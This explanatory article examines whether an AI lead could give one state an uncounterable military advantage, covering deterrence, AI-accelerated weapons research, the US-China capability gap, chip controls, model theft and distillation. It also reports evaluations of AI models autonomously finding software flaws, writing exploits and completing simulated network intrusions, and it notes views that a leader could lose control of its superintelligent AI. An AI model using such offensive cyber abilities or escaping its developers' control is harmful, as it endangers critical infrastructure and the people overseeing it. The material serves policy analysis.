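# Could a lead in AI give one state a military advantage that others cannot counter, and what would become of their sovereignty?

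## What is the claim, and what would make an advantage uncounterable?

States have long sought military power through new technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of the main fields in which they compete, with the United States in front and China second. Some researchers and company heads expect this competition to end differently from earlier ones. They claim that a state far enough ahead in AI could attack any other, through computer networks or with physical weapons, and that the target could neither stop the attack nor retaliate. The leading state might never have to attack, because the threat alone could make others comply. That would affect every other state's sovereignty, which here means its authority to run its own affairs, though lawyers and philosophers have more exact theories.

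In a hypothetical case, a prosperous country with a modern army but no nuclear weapons or AI industry of its own is in dispute with the leading AI power over a naval base. Its electricity grid fails in every region, and fails again after engineers restart the substations. Its air-defence radars show aircraft that do not exist and miss real drones. The leading power's ambassador then calls to offer help with the grid and raises the issue of the base. No government has faced this situation, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists the capabilities involved among the "superweapons" that AI might make possible: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure, next-generation drones, and a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions.

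### Block, retaliate, adapt

An advantage is uncounterable if its target cannot block the attack, cannot inflict unacceptable harm in return and cannot adapt in time. All three conditions must hold, and often only some do. For example, neither Russia nor the United States can block a full missile attack by the other. The American Strategic Defense Initiative tried to build a shield during the Cold War but failed despite heavy spending, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. But each country can still destroy the other in return, so neither gains a usable advantage from the other's inability to block an attack.

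The early American monopoly on atomic weapons could be countered because the Soviet Union had time to adapt. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a period early in the Cold War when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks, some of them senior officers, urged a preventive war before the Soviet programme caught up. President Eisenhower balked at the likely deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The Soviet Union went on to develop bombers and then intercontinental missiles, which ended the American opportunity. It needed years to do this, and it had them because the United States chose not to attack.

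### Deterrence, and the balance between attack and defence

The ability to block an attack or retaliate matters even in peacetime because it discourages attackers. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example through dense air defences and well-maintained networks. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm in return. A submarine with nuclear missiles cannot shield cities from attack, but it deters attackers because its crew could destroy their cities afterwards.

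The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker only if the means of carrying it out would survive the attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A counterforce strike threatens that capability by targeting an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, to prevent retaliation. When two rivals both have a secure second strike, neither gains by striking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. According to Pimpale, this condition requires that leaders be able and willing to order the second strike, that enough weapons survive the first, and that the retaliation hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. An attacker could end it by killing the leadership, finding every submarine or building a working missile shield. For a lead in AI to be uncounterable by a nuclear power, it would have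 to achieve something of this kind.

Willingness to use nuclear weapons may be the weakest of these supports. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asks whether a democracy would really use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one with a good chance of conquering it. An attacker might guess that it would not, so a state can have a working second-strike capability and still fail to deter an attack.

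Denial depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker. Engineered germs would spread faster than anyone could develop a cure, and operators of power and water systems leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot stop the machinery to fix them. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. Amodei is more hopeful about computer networks, where he sees at least some chance that defence will keep pace with attack.

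Amodei also argues that even if a technology favours neither side, other countries may be unable to defend themselves against the one with the most powerful AI. The offence-defence balance is therefore distinct from the AI capability gap, which is the distance between the best AI one state can use and the best a rival can use, measured in months of progress or in performance. A state with a wide lead could overwhelm a defender even if the technology favours defence. When there is hardly any gap, a technology that favours attack endangers both sides without giving either a lead.

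### How much advantage?

Writers on the subject use words like "dominance" and "superiority" for very different amounts of power. It helps to separate four, in rising order.

| Degree | What the leader can do | What a nuclear-armed rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper victories | Win battles with fewer losses and at lower cost | Fight on, inflict losses, copy the methods |
| Conventional defeat | Destroy the rival's non-nuclear forces | Threaten nuclear retaliation |
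| Nuclear primacy | Destroy the rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable retaliation | Try to rebuild, hide new weapons, find allies |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Dominate the whole world | Nothing that changes the outcome |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition, under which the leader's technology and other strengths must be enough for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any future attack. What domination requires also depends on the period, since a weapon powerful enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

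Bostrom and Pimpale disagree about whether willingness belongs in the definition. Bostrom leaves it out, while Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. By Pimpale's definition, a germ that would kill 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but would not give a democracy one. This definition is sensible for predicting what a particular government will do. Bostrom's is the safer guide for a country facing another's advantage, because a government's intentions can change faster than its arsenal.

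Hendrycks and colleagues use a coarser, two-tier scale. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and corresponds to conventional defeat in the table. "Strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leading state's mercy, so it combines nuclear primacy and world domination. These are worth separating because a state can have the first without the second. The United States had something close to nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in the early Cold War and did not come to rule the world.

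Most states have no nuclear weapons. If such a state also lacks an ally willing to use them on its behalf, destroying its conventional forces removes its means of blocking and most of its means of retaliating, and it would have to adapt under occupation or the threat of it. The same lead can therefore be uncounterable for one country and manageable for another. Much of the debate in the literature is about decisive strategic advantage, but many governments could lose control of their own affairs to a much smaller advantage.

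A state defeated on the battlefield may still refuse to submit. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but did not get the political result it wanted, though it did remove the Iraqi government it had gone to war with.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The idea is older than the present AI industry. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than any human designs an even smarter one, and the cycle repeats until people are far behind. Bostrom drew on this tradition, writing in 2005 about a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. His 2014 book argued that the first project to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual field, could become a singleton.

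Whether a lead would be decisive depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks, the first project to get there might gain technologies that its rivals would not reach for decades. Pimpale argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, need long training, which suggests the transition would take months or years. Several projects could then be going through it at the same time, making a decisive lead for any of them less likely.

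Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, turned the idea into an argument about national security in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, bases its argument on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If AI improves itself quickly enough, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough. He also thinks the leader could probably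 destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they were used.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and neither kind of forecast tests the military claim. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in being believed, because he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

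In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made the claim more cautiously. They write that a state which alone had superintelligence might overpower others as completely as the Spanish conquerors overpowered the Aztecs. But they advise against racing for that position, because they expect threatened rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

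Amodei has made the claim twice in 2026. In January he wrote that if one country's military controlled what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and others had nothing equivalent, he could hardly see how they would defend themselves. He compared it to a war between humans and mice, and argued that drones and cyberdefences would help only those with comparable AI behind them. He is less sure than Aschenbrenner about nuclear weapons, saying only that he cannot be confident the deterrent would hold. He adds that a country might be taken over through surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. By June he had written, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. His remedy is a coalition of democracies in which each country keeps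 full authority over its own affairs. His company sells AI to the American defence and intelligence agencies, which is a reason to treat his account with some care, although he also lists AI companies among those who might misuse such power.

The comparisons in these texts range from a gap of a few decades to a gap between species. They show how large an advantage each writer has in mind, but they are not evidence that AI will produce it. In all of them, the weaker side, such as Iraq in 1991 or the Aztecs, has no way to devastate the stronger side's homeland, whereas a nuclear power does. The analogies illustrate conventional defeat quite well, but the harder step of overcoming a nuclear deterrent requires separate arguments about finding submarines and intercepting missiles.

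Mateusz separates two claims that these writers tend not to distinguish. The first is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that the United States can build it from where it stands now, soon enough to justify the investment. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second. The doubts Pimpale collects are mostly practical: new weapons need energy and slow physical experiments, armies take time to absorb them, victims may still launch a few nuclear missiles, and secrets leak.

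### Those who expect something else

Many experts reject the claim, for two different reasons. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted published expert statements into three camps, but they give no figures for how many experts hold each view. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

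Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to neutralise everyone else's defences with few resources. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they think nobody is on course to learn how to control a superintelligent system. In their view, the state that wins the race would gain no advantage because it would lose control of its own weapon, and humanity might not survive. The claim about military advantage therefore assumes that the leader can control what it has built.

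The third camp, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to act more like an ordinary technology. It would take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without giving any one state the means to prevail over the rest. Many in this camp, most clearly the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expect slow progress, but the view doesn't require it. Amadori and colleagues also place Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, here because of essays in which AI transforms science and work while the geopolitical order stays broadly in place. They cite other writing by Amodei in support of the dominance doctrine. The camps overlap, and one person can hedge between them.

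Amadori and colleagues warn that this disagreement could itself lead to conflict. A government that believes AI could bring dominance may take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, and a government that sees AI as an ordinary technology would regard those measures as unprovoked aggression. Conflict could follow even if no state could have gained the advantage.

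## How would a lead in AI become a lead in weapons, and would it last?

An AI model is software, so a lead in AI becomes a military lead only after several steps. Better AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting systems speed up military research. Factories then have to turn the new designs into weapons at an affordable cost, the armed forces have to receive them in useful numbers, and soldiers have to learn to fight with them. A delay at any step gives rivals time to adapt, and if they adapt in time, they can counter the advantage.

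Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, starts from a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists or is about to. AGI here means AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argues that building it first would not automatically make the United States or China geopolitically dominant. The owner would have to find specific valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not be possible to turn AGI into geopolitical power at all.

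Stokes sees five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and knock-on effects in politics. Some of these could weaken a state as well as strengthen it. He also divides the competition between two states into four phases: both pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it alone, and both have it. An uncounterable advantage would have to arise in the third phase, so the length of that phase matters a great deal. The phase may have no clear beginning, since AGI could emerge gradually or out of sight.

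### The links, and what can break them

The first link, from better AI to faster AI research, looks strong. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories' first claim is that the companies are close to fully automating that research. They are well placed to know, though "close" is imprecise. The most likely obstacle is computing power (compute). A company can run many copies of an automated researcher, but they all need chips for their experiments, and making more copies doesn't add chips.

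The best evidence so far for the second link, from AI to military research, comes from civilian science. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examines how long some recent advances would have taken at the earlier pace. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that rate nobody would have matched the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable materials in a field that had been adding about 2,500 a year.

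The Los Alamos paper predicts something like "scientific strip-mining" wherever a computer can check an answer cheaply. Half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so even ideas with tiny odds of success become worth paying to test. This method suits code-breaking very well. It suits hypersonic missiles less, because they eventually need flight tests. The materials example has the same limit, since a list of stable compounds does not show which of them would stop a shell.

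*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February 2026, illustrates this link with a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles until late in this century. Ten years at the faster pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 the science of finding submarines would be where planners had expected it to be in about 2130. Before the twelfth boat was first deployed, the science would already be some fifty years beyond what the designers had assumed for the end of that boat's life.

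The authors offer this as an example and do not predict dates. The example covers only the step of learning how to detect a quiet submarine. A state would still need sensors spread across an ocean, with crews and ships to maintain them, and the submarine's owner could use AI to make it harder to find. Jason Pruet is an author of both this paper and the Los Alamos one, so the two are not independent judgements, and OpenAI sells the technology in question. But the authors acknowledge how little anyone has measured. They cite both the hope of Microsoft's chief executive to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 and a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer.

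At the third link, production, the number of weapons matters as much as their quality. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) draws on Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that states can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having many of the weapons that matter most, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would hold back their manufacture. Better robots or new materials would weaken this objection. Pruet and colleagues recall that the Haber-Bosch process reduced Germany's dependence on natural saltpetre for explosives, and researchers now use AI to look for substitutes for rare earths. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos whom they interviewed, thinks that a country which quietly used AI to build fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world".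 That country could pay for almost any army, though building one would still take years.

Fielding weapons, the fourth link, is the slowest. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. They say defence planners have always assumed that weapons programmes and science would advance in step. AI speeds up science but may hardly speed up weapons programmes. Their examples are among the slower cases, though. A small drone takes far less time to build than a submarine, and new software can reach machines already in service within days.

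The last step in turning a lead in AI into a lead in weapons is getting the armed forces to use it. Many of the national security leaders interviewed for the OpenAI paper called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The country with the best AI companies may have this problem too. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues found that American defence institutions had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important purposes, because they lacked the necessary computers and procurement was slow. The researchers thought China had tied its AI companies much more closely to its armed forces. The AI capability gap depends on what each state can use, so it may be narrower than the gap between the two countries' best companies.

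### What a seven-month lead is worth

Suppose two states start with equal military technology, but one is seven months ahead in AI. The leader's AI becomes good enough to make its military research run ten times faster, and the follower's AI reaches the same point seven months later. By then the leader has done research that would have taken 70 months at the old pace, while the follower has done seven months' worth, so the leader is ahead by 63 months of research, or more than five years. But the follower now also works at ten times the old pace and can do that research in 6.3 months, so by the calendar it is only 6.3 months behind.

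If the AI lead is *G* months and AI makes research *s* times faster, the leader pulls ahead by *G*(*s* − 1) months of progress at the old pace. Once the follower's research speeds up equally, it trails by *G*(*s* − 1)/*s* calendar months. As *s* rises, the gap in progress grows without limit, but the gap in time stays below *G*. People who expect a small lead to be decisive tend to be thinking of the gap in progress, and people who expect the follower to catch up tend to be thinking of the gap in time.

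Even the first number is too small for some of the comparisons in the debate. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War, for example, is based on a technology gap of 20 to 30 years. With a seven-month lead in AI, a state would have to do research about 35 times faster to open a gap of 20 years. At a tenfold speed-up, it would need a lead of about 27 months. That is within the one to three years Aschenbrenner had in mind, but well above most estimates of the current lead.

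AI is also unlikely to speed up every part of research equally. Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, shows how the slow parts limit the total speed-up. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times faster. Suppose that 30% of military research consists of things AI cannot speed up, such as flight tests, sea trials and waiting for a material to corrode. Even if everything else took no time, research would go only 3.3 times faster, and the leader's gain over seven months would drop from 63 months to about 16. If the other 70% went ten times faster, a more modest assumption, the total speed-up would be 2.7 and the gain about 12 months.

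| Speed-up of military research | Leader's gain in 7 months, at the old pace | Follower's lag by the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times (30% fixed, the rest ten times faster) | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| 3.3 times (30% fixed, the rest instant) | 16 months | 4.9 months |
| 10 times | 63 months | 6.3 months |
| 100 times | 693 months | 6.9 months |

The 30% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. It would differ between fields, from close to zero for code-breaking to perhaps most of the work for a new warhead. The law also applies to a whole weapons programme. If a programme takes two years of design and eight years of testing and building, AI that makes design ten times faster shortens it from ten years to 8.2.

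The effect of a lag of about six months therefore depends on the weapon. Suppose both states need five years to bring a new missile into service, so the leader's first missiles arrive about six months before the follower's. If each state then builds 20 a month, the leader has about 126 when the follower gets its first. It keeps that margin, which matters less as both stocks grow. The leader's monopoly is brief and small, and the follower has had years to prepare if it knew what was coming. If the leader can build in two years what takes the follower five, its monopoly lasts three years longer, and faster factories and procurement would contribute far more to the advantage than the lead in AI.

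A state that is behind in AI may not need to match the leader's weapons to deter it. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States has developed many kinds of weapon that it never deployed, and that these do not share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. They think that if it readied a broad variety of them, it could probably always inflict unacceptable harm in response to an attack. A state with nuclear weapons and a large research establishment can adapt in this way, but most states have no undeployed designs like these to draw on.

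The example also assumes that the follower eventually gets the same speed-up as the leader, which may not happen. Suppose a lack of chips means its research runs only five times faster. It is 63 months behind when it speeds up, and the gap then widens by five months every month. After a year the gap is 123 months, and the follower would need two more years to reach the point where the leader is that day. A lasting difference in speed therefore matters more than a head start. The leader could also stay in front by using its brief advantage to cripple the follower's AI programme before the follower speeds up.

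### How large is the gap now?

The seven-month figure in the example comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest a somewhat narrower gap. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were four months, or eight points on the index, behind the best closed ones. It also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so the top score must have been rising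 unusually fast when the gap was only four months. A gap measured in months therefore depends on how fast the leader has recently improved as well as on how far behind the follower is.

Later reports disagree about whether the AI gap between the US and China is narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a record low of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on copying.

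These figures can all be accurate, because a percentage difference in test scores does not convert into months. On tests that the best models have nearly mastered, a difference of 3% can hide a large difference in ability. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. The Chinese company Moonshot released its largest model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared these results with those of three American models. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so its model probably does somewhat worse on a neutral selection.

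None of these comparisons can include models that a company keeps to itself. Epoch dates a model by its release. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese laboratory releases its model immediately, a measured gap of seven months means a true gap of 11. Chinese laboratories could be holding models back too, which would make the true gap smaller. The error matters most for the military question, because the models a company withholds as too powerful or too dangerous are the ones an army would most want. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside, in which case rivals would not know they had a lead to adapt to.

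tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a different complaint. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they owe to the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from suppliers and the use of American models. Their concern is what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for safety's sake. But the distinction is just as useful here. If much of China's progress depends on access to American work, then the United States could widen the gap by closing off that access.

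### What widens the gap

Compute is the clearest advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Epoch AI found that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A company with less compute can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users.

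That difference would matter more once AI does the research. If progress depends on how many automated researchers a country can run, five times the compute could mean the kind of lasting difference in speed described above. Nobody knows how closely compute and the speed of research are connected. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI compute would make discoveries decisively faster, and add that a country could weaken itself by spending too much on the wrong path. They propose tracking "National Inference Compute", the amount of AI output of a given quality that a country can sustain. They would also track how long a government would need to bring that capacity under its control in an emergency. The second measure usefully corrects the first, since a data centre busy with customers' requests adds little to a war effort until someone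 redirects it.

A report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes an economic version of the same feedback. It introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that sustains itself. The leader puts its AI to work, reinvests the proceeds in more AI, and pulls further ahead, until followers have little hope of catching up. This would answer the objection that weapons take years to build, because the leader's economic advantage would keep growing in the meantime. But the process would be slow and visible, which would give other states time to respond.

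The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chips during 2026. In January the government began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is not the best American chip, but CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) judges it a significant step up from anything China can obtain at home. Chinese companies could also use a well-known loophole, renting time on advanced chips in other countries without importing any. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule with the stated aim of stopping companies from getting round the restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026).

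The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that chips sent there would be diverted. Some of these transactions are exempt if they involve American-owned companies.

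IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief written before the rule, estimated that the remote-access loophole could raise China's available compute by at least 60% in 2026. If that is right, losing all of that access would cut China's total by more than a third. The actual effect will depend on enforcement and on how officials interpret "significant". Chips already in China will keep working, and Chinese factories will make more. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, whose work appears in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), therefore want tighter limits on chipmaking machines. They argue that such limits restrict what China can produce for years, while limits on chips affect what it can acquire now.

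### What closes it

A follower already knows what works. It can also learn from the leader's models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In another of the studies collected by CNAS, Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum describe "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their abilities, making progress at a speed and scale that their own compute would not allow. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so if the leading companies kept their best systems internal, followers could learn less this way, and the true gap would also become harder to measure.

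Theft would close the gap more completely. A model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, fit on ordinary storage devices. A common framework rates security on five levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that a few months' work is unlikely to raise them to four or five. They conclude that security at 2025 levels could not stop a capable state from stealing a model. CNAS's study of AGI recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

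A stolen model still needs chips to run on. The thief gets an AI of the same quality but may be able to run only a fifth as many copies as the owner. That might be enough to design one cyberweapon, but probably not to automate a whole country's military research.

More efficient methods help the follower too. Laboratories that are short of compute have a strong reason to use it efficiently, and Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's results, at least on some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. They also give the counterargument that if AI starts to discover better algorithms, each generation could make the next one cheaper to build, and the leader would have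 those algorithms first. It would then matter how long the leader could keep them secret.

Secrets may not last as long as they used to. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before academics discovered it independently. Pruet and colleagues use this history to argue that a clever enough person or a good enough AI could rediscover any secret about how the physical world works. A follower with strong AI could work out the leader's new weapon without spying, especially once it knew that such a weapon was possible.

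Most of these routes close the gap between the United States and China, but they do much less for a country with few chips and no frontier laboratory. Such a country can download an open-weight model a few months behind the best, but it has little capacity to run the model on a large scale and no arms industry to use the results. Pruet and colleagues warn that if the important capabilities require far more computing than anyone has yet paid for, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other states might face "military irrelevancy" without an international agreement.

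### Can a state dominate a rival that is only slightly behind?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any level of AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone who has not reached it, as arguments for racing to AGI often assume. If AI progress is divided into capability levels, a state with level 30 AI might well overpower a state at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. There may be no level at which a state gains power over a rival just one level below. If so, being first to AGI would decide very little, and a state would have to be far ahead to overpower others. Distillation, theft and sabotage by worried rivals all make such a lead hard to achieve.

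In the example with a tenfold speed-up, the follower is 6.3 months behind by the calendar but more than five years behind in technology, which could be several steps on the ladder rather than one. Whether the follower is only "slightly behind" therefore depends on how fast research is moving at the time. The ladder argument is strongest if progress stays gradual and weakest during an intelligence explosion, when a few months could cover many steps.

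Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a very rapid intelligence explosion makes it more likely that the leader loses control of its AI, and the advantage with it. This is a good reason not to want such a race, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody could win one, because a leader might take the risk and be lucky. They don't consider any of their arguments conclusive, and claim only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. They add that if AI does not provide a decisive advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, since the other nations could at least resist the winner jointly and might catch up in time.

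Small differences between AI systems can still matter a great deal where there is a threshold. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps in military planning, which are moves that look attractive until a planner follows the consequences far enough ahead. If a trap becomes apparent only at the twelfth step, a side whose AI reliably looks 13 steps ahead can set it, and a side whose AI looks 11 steps ahead will walk into it. A single trap wins a battle or a campaign at most, and a defender who suspects one can keep reserves or decline the bait. The example makes easier victories plausible, and perhaps conventional defeat, but it does not establish a path to world domination.

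The same paper describes "spiky" AI, a pattern between gradual and abrupt progress in which AI is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and unremarkable in others. Its example is cybersecurity, where models have improved very quickly. A state with an advantage there would skip most of the steps between a lead in AI and a usable weapon, because attack software needs no shipyard or rare materials. The state can use it within days of finding that it works. A lead of six months would hardly matter for a new class of submarine, but it could be long enough to plan and carry out an attack on another country's networks.

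## Could a state's computer networks be attacked beyond its power to defend them?

Power companies, banks, ministries and armies worldwide share much of their software, including a few operating systems and browsers and a lot of free code maintained by small groups of volunteers. A flaw in this software can let an intruder into every network that uses it. A state whose AI found such flaws much faster than anyone else's would learn how to break into many countries' systems at once, and it could keep the flaws secret until it wanted to attack.

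States already do this on a smaller scale. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes for the United States and also protects the country's most sensitive government networks. Nakashima and Timberg (2017), in *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose*, reported that the agency used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals and computers in some 150 countries. Many victims had not installed the patch.

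Undisclosed software flaws used to stay secret for years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept to itself. The average flaw stayed usable for almost seven years, and in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed fewer than 6% of them. But at that time, a search for flaws took skilled people weeks or months. AI lets the leading state find and stockpile more flaws, but it also makes it more likely that somebody else's AI will find the same ones. The leader's secrets should last longer the further other states' AI lags behind.

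### What Mythos and its successors could do

The clearest evidence of how well AI can find security flaws comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection, asked the model to find a security flaw and left it to work alone. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

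An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, which is often harder than finding the flaw. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this with flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so these attacks might not have worked on an ordinary user's computer.

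The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated company network, where an intruder must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, a task it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

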